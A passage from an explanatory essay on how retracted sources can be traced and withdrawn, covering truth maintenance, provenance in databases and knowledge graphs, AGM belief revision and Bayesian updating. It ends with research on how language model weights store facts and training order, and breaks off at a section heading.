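Calculating the probability that a conclusion survives takes more care, because its derivations can share sources. Suppose that each of the three papers independently has a 10% chance of being retracted next year. The conclusion survives if C survives (0.9) and at least one of A and B does (0.99), which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from C. {A, C} and {B, C} each have a 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, chance of surviving, and adding these would give an impossible 1.62. Green and colleagues handle such cases by letting the variables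 stand for events, which they combine by union and intersection before calculating any probability.

A polynomial contains more information than an ATMS label, and Tannen shows how to reduce a polynomial to a label. For example, in 2x²y + xy + 5y² + xz, the coefficients count how often each derivation occurs, and the exponents count how often it uses a source. Dropping both leaves xy + y + xz. The term xy is redundant because y suffices without x, so the result is y + xz. As a label, this would be {{y}, {x, z}}.

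The polynomial can also be much shorter than the label when left factored. For the conclusion with 20 papers and 1,024 support sets, the factored form is a product of ten brackets with two letters each. Withdrawing a paper means changing its letter to 0. Recording provenance can also require only modest extra storage. Tannen gives an overhead of about 30% for Orchestra, a data-sharing system.

The algebra is weaker than Doyle's system in one respect. Addition and multiplication cover conclusions drawn from the presence of information, but not from its absence, such as when no journal has retracted a paper. Tannen wrote in 2017 that it was still unclear how to track negative information.

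### Deleting and rederiving

A large database can store its facts and rules without keeping a label or polynomial for each derived fact, and work out the consequences of a deletion when one occurs. Recomputing every derived fact wastes computation when only a few inputs have changed. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) presents algorithms that update only what a change affects.

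Delete-and-rederive works in two passes. After someone deletes A, the first pass deletes every fact with a derivation that used A, then repeats this for each fact it deleted. In the example, it deletes the blood pressure claim and then Z. The second pass restores any deleted fact that still follows from what remains. It restores the blood pressure claim from B, then Z from that claim and C. If someone deletes C instead, the first pass deletes the stroke claim and Z, and the second pass restores neither.

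The first pass deliberately removes too much. This is safe because the second pass restores every fact that still has support, but it can be slow when most facts have several derivations. Gupta and colleagues also gave a counting algorithm, which stores the number of derivations of each fact and deletes a fact when its count reaches zero. Deleting A would lower the count for the blood pressure claim from two to one, and the algorithm would not need to process Z.

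Counting derivations fails when facts can support each other in a circle. In the earlier example, the blood pressure claim has three derivations, from A, B and Z. Deleting papers A and B leaves only the derivation from Z, which itself depends on the blood pressure claim, so neither claim's count reaches zero and neither is withdrawn. Delete-and-rederive handles the circle correctly because it removes both claims before looking for fresh support.

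The later *Backward/Forward* algorithm looks for another derivation of each fact before deleting it. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (2017) combines these approaches for Datalog, a language for writing database rules. One of its algorithms counts recursive derivations, which can be circular, separately from nonrecursive ones, so the first pass wrongly deletes fewer facts.

### Choosing what to delete

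All these methods start from a known source and find the claims to withdraw. Working backwards from a false claim to what supports it is much harder. Suppose a large, careful trial shows that the drug does not reduce strokes. Something behind Z must be wrong, and the maintainer wants to withdraw as little as possible. She has to break every support set, either by withdrawing C alone or by withdrawing both A and B.

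Withdrawing C removes fewer papers, but C may also support claims about dozens of other drugs, in which case withdrawing A and B would undermine fewer claims. With two support sets, she can compare the options by hand. In general, finding the smallest group of sources that includes at least one member of every support set is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only moderately with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

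*Keep Your Receipts* makes the same point about databases, citing a 2002 result by Buneman and colleagues that minimal deletion is NP-hard even when the recorded justifications are correct. The result concerns the worst case, so many practical cases may still be easy. It also doesn't affect an ordinary retraction, because the journal has already named the source to withdraw.

The smallest deletion may not be the most reasonable one, and theories of rational belief change give more guidance on which claim to give up. Exact versions of those theories can also be intractable. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) argues that this makes the programs of the 1970s and 1980s worth revisiting, because their designers had to make them run on limited computers and update their beliefs step by step.

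### Sources in knowledge graphs

Much of the world's structured data is now stored in knowledge graphs, which represent claims as links between named things. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains RDF, a standard format for these graphs. Its basic unit is a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as "the drug – lowers – blood pressure".

An RDF triple has no place for a source. An RDF graph is also a set, so if someone loads the same triple from paper A and paper B, the graph contains it once and doesn't show that two papers reported it. Source information is lost in a similar way in a language model's weights, but in RDF the loss is easy to prevent.

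Named graphs are one way to record which paper each triple came from. The database keeps each paper's triples in a separate graph with an identifier, to which it can attach the paper's title, date and status. If papers A and B make the same claim, both graphs contain the triple for it. If a journal retracts A, an administrator can delete or exclude A's graph and leave B's untouched. This works well when a whole paper is withdrawn, but is clumsy when a correction affects one figure in a long paper.

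Statement-level annotation is finer-grained, because it attaches a source to a single triple. The older method, reification, creates a new entry that stands for the triple, identifies its subject, predicate and object, and then links the entry to a source. This takes several extra triples for each claim. RDF 1.2 offers a shorter way to refer to a triple directly. With either method, describing a triple doesn't assert it, so a database can stop asserting a result and still keep the true record that paper A reported it.

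In 2013, the W3C published PROV, a vocabulary for describing the steps between source and claim. It distinguishes entities (such as a paper or a dataset), activities (such as an analysis) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). An activity uses some entities and generates others. For example, one could record that a reviewer's analysis used papers A and C and generated claim Z, and that the reviewer belonged to a certain hospital. PROV also has terms for revising and invalidating an entity.

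PROV gives databases a common way to exchange such records, but other software must work out what follows from a withdrawal. Its simplest relation, "was derived from", can also lead to the mistake that Green and colleagues identified. If an author links Z to A, B and C with this relation alone, nobody can tell which papers suffice together. To show this, she would have to describe the derivation from A and C separately from the derivation from B and C.

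Wikidata, the free knowledge graph that volunteers and automated programs edit alongside Wikipedia, is a large-scale example. Editors can attach one or more references to each statement, with details such as a publication, a web address or the date they consulted the source. Each statement also has a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. Simple queries return the preferred statements, or the normal ones if none are preferred, and skip the deprecated ones.

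Deprecation suits a withdrawn claim that many people still repeat. If editors deleted the claim, someone might add it again from an old copy of the paper. A deprecated statement stays visible with its references, and editors can add why they deprecated it.

However, Wikidata attaches the rank to the statement rather than the source, so when a journal retracts a paper, someone has to find each statement that cites it and check whether the other references still support the statement. Editors can record that they inferred one statement from another item, but Wikidata doesn't require this, so a list of statements that cite a paper can miss many that depend on it.

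References are also optional, and some only name the Wikipedia edition from which a program copied the statement. Two references to different editions may both lead back to one newspaper article, or to no source, without the reader knowing, as in the case where B copied A. Counting the statements with references would therefore overstate how many have evidence that a reader could check.

### If the recorded reasons are wrong

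The methods for propagating a withdrawal are exact only with respect to the recorded reasons. A TMS treats each claim as an uninterpreted symbol, so it can't detect a bad inference or a missing paper. De Kleer promises labels that are sound and complete only with respect to the justifications that the problem solver supplied.

Different gaps in the record cause different errors. If nobody recorded paper B, the label of Z is {{A, C}}, and retracting A removes Z even though B and C still support it. If someone recorded B but left out that the inference also needs C, the label is {{A, C}, {B}}, and Z wrongly remains after C is retracted. The second error is probably worse in practice, because nothing prompts anyone to check a claim that hasn't changed.

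The program also has to recognise the same claim in different words. De Kleer requires two identical pieces of data to share one node, and leaves it to the problem solver to ensure this. Careful indexing can do this for equations, but scientific prose is much harder. If A reports that the drug "lowers blood pressure" and B that it "has an antihypertensive effect", a program may file these as separate claims, attach only A to Z and never find the second support set.

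Delete-and-rederive relies on the rules instead of a stored list of reasons, so it assumes that running them again on the same inputs gives the same conclusions. A database engine is designed to do this. It can also record its reasons as it works, since applying a rule and recording it are nearly the same operation. *Keep Your Receipts* points out that the reasons a language model gives for a conclusion may not be what produced it, and that a second run may produce a different conclusion.

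## Which belief to give up when sources conflict

A retraction identifies the source that failed, but sources can also contradict each other when none has been retracted. In the imagined trial, for example, the drug didn't reduce strokes. A reader who accepts that result has to give up Z and at least one of the claims behind it, but the trial doesn't show which.

The standard theory of such choices is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who set it out in 1985 in *On the logic of theory change*. It grew partly out of work on changes in legal codes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006).

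### The AGM theory

AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows logically from its members. Nobody actually believes all the consequences of her beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what she is committed to believing. Three operations change K:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and its consequences, and removes nothing.
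- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes enough sentences that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

A retraction usually calls for contraction, because the reader should stop asserting a claim without asserting its opposite. The new trial calls for revision. The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two operations, with ¬p standing for "not p":

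$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

To accept that the drug doesn't reduce strokes, the reader first stops believing that it does and then adds the new finding. Adding a sentence is easy, so most of the theory concerns contraction. It has six basic postulates, in which Cn(X) means all the logical consequences of X, and Cn(∅) is therefore the set of logical truths:

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
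|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains all its own consequences | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) |
| Success | p is gone, unless it is a logical truth | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K ÷ p |
| Inclusion | Contraction adds nothing | K ÷ p ⊆ K |
| Vacuity | If K didn't contain p, nothing changes | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K |
| Extensionality | Equivalent sentences get the same treatment | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K ÷ p = K ÷ q |
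| Recovery | Adding p back restores everything lost | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p |

The postulates for revision are similar. The result must contain p, must be consistent if p is, and must equal K + p when p doesn't contradict K.

A contraction satisfies all six postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction. This kind of contraction finds every maximal subset of K that doesn't imply p, selects the best of these subsets, and keeps only the sentences that the selected subsets have in common.

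These rules still leave the reader a choice. Suppose she believes that the drug lowers blood pressure (from A and B) and that if it lowers blood pressure, it reduces strokes (from C). After the new trial, she can keep the claim about blood pressure, the link to strokes, or neither, and still satisfy the postulates. If she keeps the link and accepts the trial, she must conclude that the drug does not lower blood pressure, which contradicts the direct measurements in A and B.

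Gärdenfors proposed giving up the less entrenched belief, where epistemic entrenchment ranks beliefs by their value for inquiry and deliberation. For example, a person would normally give up a single observation before a law of nature. If p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, because one can't consistently give up q and keep p. A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part.

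Unless p is a logical truth, a belief q survives the removal of p exactly when p is less entrenched than "p or q", which is equivalent to "if p is false, q is still true". So the reader keeps the claim about blood pressure if she is more committed to "even if the drug doesn't reduce strokes, it lowers blood pressure" than she was to Z. The same condition applies to the link to strokes. The two beliefs can't both meet it, because the two conditionals together imply Z, so at least one of them is no more entrenched than Z.

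Since two papers report direct measurements of blood pressure, a sensible reader would probably keep that claim and give up the link. But this judgment about evidence comes from outside the theory. Almeida and Casals point out that AGM requires a ranking of beliefs but gives little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts.

### Recovery and belief bases

Recovery is the most disputed postulate. One argument for it is that a person who stops believing she has a dollar in her pocket, and then believes it again, seems to end up with the beliefs she started with. Recovery also prevents needless losses. A reader who responded to one retraction by giving up everything except logical truths would satisfy the other five postulates but not Recovery.

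The best-known counterexample to recovery is Sven Ove Hansson's, and it involves a discredited source. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra had a child. Recovery then requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only evidence for either was the novel.

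This happens because K includes every logical consequence of the reader's beliefs. If she believes that Cleopatra had a son, K also contains "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". That conditional doesn't imply that Cleopatra had a child, so AGM contraction leaves it in K. When the reader learns that there was a child, she concludes again that Cleopatra had a son, even though she has discarded the novel's claims.

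Some authors still defend recovery. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* accepts that the counterexamples have intuitive force, but argues that anyone serious about minimal change needs some postulate like recovery. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) allows that recovery may be questionable if contraction means an actual change of mind in response to new information, but finds it natural under a different interpretation. A retraction does involve an actual change of mind, so recovery may be questionable there.

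Dropping recovery is difficult. *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (2016) lists several contraction operations that don't satisfy it. One of them, severe withdrawal, has the strange property that no two beliefs are independent, apart from logical truths. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then either giving up the first belief makes her lose the second, or giving up the second makes her lose the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the search for a plausible alternative on logically closed sets as still open.

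Hansson's work on belief bases instead changes what is stored. A belief base contains only the beliefs that someone holds independently, and her other beliefs are whatever follows from these. The reader's base contains "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter". She has to give up both when she stops believing that Cleopatra had a child, and the conditional disappears with them because it was never in the base. If she later learns that Cleopatra did have a child, she doesn't regain either belief.

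Bases also distinguish basic beliefs from derived ones, which closed sets don't. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. The two bases have the same consequences, so K is the same for both men. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still believes that Smith will vote for it, but Bob now believes that she won't.

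AGM can reproduce this result by giving Abe and Bob different rules for selecting subsets. But then the information about how each man holds his beliefs is in his selection rule, and anyone who sees only K can't predict which beliefs either man will give up.

One way to contract a base is to remove at least one claim from every support set of the unwanted claim, as the database maintainer had to do for Z. Logicians call these sets kernels. But a base, like a plain RDF graph, doesn't show how many papers reported a claim.

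### Should a belief go when its reasons go?

Suppose journals retract both A and B, and no one has run a new trial. The reader has lost her only argument for Z, but nothing she still believes contradicts it. On the foundations view, she should give Z up. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes this as the view that a person should hold a derived belief if and only if she has at least one noncircular argument for it from basic beliefs. On the coherence view, it doesn't matter how she came by a belief, so she may keep Z as long as it fits with her other beliefs. Truth maintenance systems are the usual example of the foundations view, and AGM of the coherence view.

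The argument for giving up Z is that everything the reader knew about the drug came from the two retracted papers. If she keeps recommending it to prevent strokes, she is still acting on their results, even if she describes them differently.

The coherence view seems much more plausible when we consider the limits of memory. Experiments have shown that people rarely remember the reasons for their beliefs, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman used this finding to argue against theories that require them to. Most adults believe that smoking causes lung cancer but couldn't name a study that shows it. It would be absurd for them to give up the belief, since forgetting a reason is no evidence that the reason was bad. Information also takes effort to acquire, which is a reason not to discard it. Gärdenfors added that recording every reason takes too much computation, and that an entrenchment ranking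 can sometimes serve the same purpose.

Doyle replies that a ranking detailed enough to recover the reasons would take at least as much work to update as the reasons themselves. He also argues that the two views are closer than their supporters think, because a truth maintenance system also tries to change as few beliefs as it can. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* claims to prove that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. Pollock and Gillies disagree in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, arguing that a working theory must consider the arguments that support each belief as well as the beliefs and the logical relations between them.

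An equivalence proof wouldn't settle the practical question. Even if a ranking can reproduce every revision that recorded reasons would produce, someone has to construct it, and to rank Z correctly she would need to know that Z depended on A and B. Harman's argument is convincing about sources a person has forgotten, but much less so about sources she knows have failed. A language model can't easily tell these two cases apart, because it has no record linking Z to A and B.

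### Letting the more credible source win

A belief's entrenchment can be based on the credibility of its source. Johnson and Shapiro (1999), in *Says Who?*, added this method to SNePS, a symbolic reasoning program. A user ranks the sources, and the program treats claims from more credible sources as more entrenched.

The demonstration uses deliberately silly sources. A holy book states that old people are smart, a professor says that graduates are smart, a nerd says that athletes aren't smart, and a sexist says that women aren't smart. The user ranks these sources in that order and ranks a fifth source, Fran, above the nerd and the sexist. Fran then reports that she is an old female athlete with a degree.

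The program infers from the holy book's rule that Fran is smart and from the sexist's rule that she isn't. It traces the contradiction to those two rules and Fran's description of herself, and removes the sexist's rule because its source ranks lowest. As it continues reasoning, it finds that the nerd's rule conflicts with both the holy book's rule and the professor's. It removes the nerd's rule too, because that rule has the least credible source and is involved in both conflicts. The program ends up believing that Fran is smart, without any intervention from the user.

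Besides credibility, the program considers which statements appear in the most conflicts and which support the fewest other beliefs, since removing these does less damage. It looks for the smallest group of suspects that these criteria produce, alone or in combination, and uses credibility to break ties. The program can therefore give up a fairly credible statement and keep a less credible one if the other two criteria give a shorter list. If more than one suspect remains, the program asks the user.

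The program stores each source as a separate belief about a claim, such as "the professor is the source of this rule", so a user can change the source without deleting the claim. But it treats claims with no recorded source as more credible than claims with one. That may be reasonable when a careful user has typed in a few background facts, but it would be a very poor default for claims that a language model has learned from the web.

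Johnson and Shapiro assume one source per claim and leave open whether three weak sources should outweigh a strong one. A ranking isn't enough to decide this, because it gives the order of the sources but not how much better one is than another. Johnson and Shapiro also ask what should happen to earlier decisions when a source's credibility changes.

### A worked example with probabilities

Bayesian methods replace the ranking with numbers. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a report as how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update, convert the starting credence to odds and multiply by the ratio for each independent report:

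$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 0.2 that the drug lowers blood pressure, or odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Papers A and B each report that it does, with a likelihood ratio of 9. After A, her odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, a credence of 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. If B is independent, her odds rise to 2.25 × 9 = 20.25, a credence of 0.95.

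Now suppose she learns that A's data were fabricated without regard to the truth, so A's report is no longer evidence either way. She divides her odds by 9, which returns her probability to 0.69. If B had only copied A, B's report should never have raised her probability above 0.69, and discarding A's report should return it to 0.2. A reader who wrongly treated B as independent would stop at 0.69.

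Often she won't know whether B copied A. To handle this, she needs slightly more than the ratio. Say that an honest study reports an effect 90% of the time if the drug works and 10% of the time if it doesn't, and that there is an even chance that B is a copy. The calculation then averages over the two possibilities:

| | B is independent | Even chance that B copied A | B copied A |
|---|---|---|---|
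| Both reports stand | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| A is void | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The 0.30 is much closer to 0.20 than to 0.69. The agreement itself makes copying more likely, because a copy was certain to agree with A and an independent study might have disagreed.

A credence alone therefore doesn't determine how to revise it. Suppose two readers both started at 0.2 and moved to 0.69, one after reading A and the other after reading B, an independent study. If A turns out to be void, the first reader should return to 0.2 and the second should stay at 0.69. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of which reports each reader has read and how those reports depend on each other.

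It also matters what the reader treats as evidence. Bayes' rule sets the new probability of any claim x, after learning s, to

$$p'(x) = \frac{p(s \text{ and } x)}{p(s)}$$

This gives s itself a probability of 1, and no later use of the rule can lower it. A reader who took "A's finding is correct" as her evidence could therefore never give it up. It is better for her to use "A reported this finding", which remains true after a retraction, and to treat A's reliability as a separate, uncertain matter. She can then update on the retraction in the normal way, as new evidence about A's reliability.

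### Whether the norms apply to a language model

These theories describe how a rational person should change her mind, but their norms may not apply to language models. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes irrational systems, which violate norms that apply to them, from arational systems, such as toasters, to which the norms don't apply.

They argue that a model with only pretraining is arational. A belief is defective if it is false, but such a model's internal states are defective only if they predict text badly. Its training text contradicts itself, so a model that learned it well might contradict itself too. If developers reward truthful answers in further training, truth can become a standard for the model's states, and norms of coherence then apply.

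They define a model's credence, or degree of belief, in a claim as the probability that it answers "yes" or something equivalent when asked whether the claim is true, divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no" answers. They use a standard argument that credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in Z and 0.5 in not-Z. The Brier score, one measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared distances from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The model scores 0.34 if Z is true and 0.74 if Z is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, would score 0.32 and 0.72. These scores are lower in both cases, meaning the credences are more accurate, so a system that aims at truth has a reason to prefer them.

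Hofweber and colleagues don't extend the norms of coherence to changes of belief over time. They think it is unclear what would count as evidence for a current model, so the norm of Bayesian updating doesn't yet apply. When a developer edits a model's weights, the model isn't responding to reasons, so the norms of coherence apply only to the resulting state.

If they are right, the norms that apply to models are little help when a source is withdrawn. After journals retract A and B, a model could have a credence of 0.2 that the drug lowers blood pressure and 0.95 that it reduces strokes. These credences are probabilistically coherent, since a drug could prevent strokes in some other way. The problem is that the model no longer has any reason for the 0.95, and coherence doesn't require one.

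If, as Shanahan holds, a bare language model only predicts sequences, then it is premature to talk about its rationality. One can also doubt that training a model to be truthful makes truth a standard for it. Hofweber and colleagues themselves mention the worry that human feedback rewards what the rater believes, which isn't always true. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, is more willing to apply the theory, and models the training of a neural network as a series of AGM-style revisions and contractions. But his networks have only binary inputs and outputs and are far simpler than language models. Even if training can be described this way, it doesn't follow that a network ought to obey the postulates.

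A developer can use the theories without settling this. The norms certainly apply to her, so she can work out what a well-informed person would believe after a retraction and try to make the model assert that.

Testing whether a model is rational in its own right is harder. A model that contradicts itself may have failed to be coherent, or it may have learned accurately from incoherent text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by pretraining models from scratch on partly synthetic text whose coherence the researchers control.

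## What the weights keep of a source

A reader who remembers which reports she has read and how they depend on each other can work out what to believe after a retraction. A language model answering without documents has only its weights, so its ability to do the same depends on how much of this history they preserve. A memory small enough to calculate by hand shows what training loses.

### A memory with one fact

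The memory is a grid of numbers, W, which all start at zero. A question goes in as a list of numbers k, called a key, and the memory returns the list Wk. Let k stand for "What does the drug do to blood pressure?" and let v, the value, stand for "It lowers it". The key has length 1. Each document that pairs k with v moves the memory's answer halfway to v:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + 0.5\,(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}$$

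The term in brackets is the current error, and multiplying by k<sup>⊤</sup> ties the correction to this key. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, makes the same kind of correction.

Training starts with Paper A. The memory returns 0 beforehand, so the error is v, and it returns 0.5v afterwards. Training then continues with Paper B, which reports the same result in the same words. The error is now 0.5v, and training on B corrects half of it, so the memory returns 0.75v.

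Training on A twice would have left the same numbers in W. Someone who has only W can't tell whether the training data contained two papers or one paper twice, and she would need to know that if a journal retracted A.

Better records would not be enough either. Suppose the developer logged every change to W, and after the retraction she subtracts the change that A made:

| Training | What the memory returns |
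|---|---|
| A | 0.5v |
| A, then B | 0.75v |
| A twice | 0.75v |
| A, then B, minus A's logged change | 0.25v |
| B alone | 0.5v |

She wanted the memory that training on B alone would have produced, which returns 0.5v, but hers returns 0.25v. B made a smaller change than it would have made alone, because A had already taught half of the answer. So even a perfect log of the changes doesn't directly give the weights that training without A would have produced.

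Subtraction works for the most recent document, because taking away B's change leaves 0.5v, the same result as training on A alone. But to remove A properly, the developer has to return to the weights from before A and repeat all the later training. For a large language model, that could mean repeating most of an expensive training run.

### Why real documents leave more traces

The example is unusually bad for tracing because A and B use identical words. Suppose B asks about the drug in slightly different terms, which gives a second key k′ that overlaps with k by 0.8 (an overlap of 1 would make the keys identical). After A, the memory already returns 0.4v for B's wording. B corrects half of the remaining error, so the final memory is

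$$W = 0.5\,v k^{\top} + 0.3\,v k'^{\top}$$

It returns 0.74v for A's wording and 0.70v for B's. Training on A twice would give 0.75v and 0.60v. The result for B's wording now distinguishes the two histories, but only if someone knows that wording and tries it.

Real papers differ in much more than one phrase. Each has its own authors, figures, tables and wording, and any of these can leave a trace in the weights. These traces are why a large model can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, and why it may be possible to estimate a document's influence.

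These traces still don't amount to a record. Other pairs of documents, with other wordings, would leave exactly the same W.

When documents disagree, the weights can keep a trace of the order in which the model was trained on them. Suppose document A gives the answer v, and document B uses the same wording but gives the answer u. Training on A and then B produces 0.25v + 0.5u, while the reverse order produces 0.5v + 0.25u. The later document counts twice as much, a simple version of an effect that researchers have since found in real models.

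### Where a model stores a fact

Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers each have two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) summarises research suggesting that MLPs often store facts as pairs of keys and values, so the one-fact memory is a crude version of what real models seem to contain.

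Finding where a model stores a fact is a different task from finding where the fact came from. The small memory stores everything in W, so we know where the fact is, but that doesn't help us decide whether A or B taught it. A developer could also know that A taught a fact without knowing which layers hold it. Knowing the location would still be useful after a retraction if she could use it to identify which weights to change.

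Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method for locating facts, causal tracing, in 2022. It uses a network's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a particular text. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model normally and save its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
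2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy version again, but put back the saved activations for one token at one layer. If the probability recovers, those activations carried information about the answer.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

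An effect of 0 means the saved activations made no difference, and 1 means they restored the original probability. Putting back one layer's activations usually has little effect, so researchers put back those of several neighbouring layers at once.

Across many facts, MLPs in the early and middle layers had the largest average effects, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues therefore designed ROME, an editing method that changes a single MLP layer in that range. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that they had found where models store facts.

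Hase and colleagues checked whether this held for individual facts. They took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME to replace them with false ones at nine layers. If tracing identifies the right place to edit, edits should work best at the layers where a fact has a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

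ROME's scores may have left little variation for tracing to explain. The average was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the last layer probably accounts for much of what the choice of layer explained. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, and with tasks such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these tests, tracing accounted for at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

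Edits also worked at nearly every layer. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME normally changes, yet ROME could still override them. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They caution that they tested only short English prompts and no model larger than GPT-J.

### What later work adds

The average pattern has held up. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated causal tracing on four models, including two that learn to fill in hidden words instead of predicting text from left to right. All four showed an early site in the MLPs at the end of the subject's name.

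The layer where causal tracing locates an individual fact can change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16 for one wording, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for a third. A developer who wanted to edit one layer would get a different recommendation from each of these wordings.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer an explanation. They looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name for the model to answer correctly. In their example, the prompt asked for Angela Merkel's mother tongue. They let a few chosen layers process her name normally and filled the layers in between with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it didn't need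 those layers.

In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, recalling most facts required several layers, often not adjacent. For most facts, at least one other set of layers could also produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it interferes with a necessary step, which needn't be where the model stores the fact. If so, an edit might stop the model from recalling a retracted claim through one set of layers but not through another.

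Successfully editing a model in one place is also weak evidence that the edited information is stored there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in general, rather than particular facts, in Alpaca-7B. Earlier researchers had used a simple classifier to find 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads (separate units within its attention layers) that seemed to encode truthfulness. A basic edit worked much better on those heads than on random ones. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit to each set of heads, 16 random heads were often just as good. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time and found 5 where an edit improved truthfulness as much as retraining across the model did.

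Where an edit is made in the model still matters. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that an edit may be easier to get around if it changes how a model extracts an answer but not the stage that looks up the fact. An ordinary test of editing could miss this difference, because the model gives the new answer either way.

To properly test a claim about where a model stores a fact, researchers need to know the right location in advance. Comparing two methods of finding facts isn't enough, since both could be wrong. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the locations themselves. They divided 1,200 invented personal profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights they had set aside for this purpose. When the models trained on a profile, only its group's weights could change.

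Existing methods for removing facts mostly missed the weights that stored them. When Boglioni and colleagues applied a simple method to the correct weights, it erased the facts well, and they were hard to recover. Knowing where facts are stored can therefore help a lot, at least in a model built this way.

In such a model, a fact's location in the weights would also give some information about its origin, because each group of profiles has its own weights. But this works only because the researchers assigned the weights before training, which developers don't normally do.

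### When the model learned something

A model's weights could show roughly when it learned a claim, even if they don't show which document the claim came from. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, tested this by controlling the order of training. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, so the model couldn't use what it had already learned about the person.

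They then split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a narrower dataset. Each stage was five epochs, or passes through that group's data.

After the last stage, they gave the model questions of a kind it hadn't seen in fine-tuning, such as what one of the strings means, and recorded its activations. They averaged the activations for each group and projected the averages onto a plane. The six points lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training.

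Averages can line up even if individual cases overlap too much to tell apart. So the researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from activations, to tell people in the first stage from people in the last. The probes were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were tested on people they hadn't been trained on, so they couldn't have just memorised each person's stage. They were less accurate at telling neighbouring stages apart, particularly the early ones.

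Several checks support the result. Probes did no better than guessing when the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, or hadn't trained on them at all. The same ordering appeared in models from another family, Qwen2.5, and in a model that saw each training example only once, so repeating the data can't explain it.

A probe can find information that a model has no way of using, so the researchers also tested whether the model itself could identify the stage. They took a model fine-tuned in two stages and trained it further to identify which stage a string came from. On strings left out of this extra training, it was right 79.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This doesn't show that a model can identify the stage without being trained to, or that it uses this information when it answers ordinary questions.

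The trace was also surprisingly persistent. Training doesn't necessarily remove a distinction that is no longer useful. The researchers trained the six-stage model for another 30 epochs on all the groups mixed together, which made the distinction between them useless for training. The probes' accuracy on the first and last stages fell from over 90% to about 63%, mostly in the first few epochs. In a version with more natural wording, it fell from about 80% to about 60%.

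### Recency or amount of exposure

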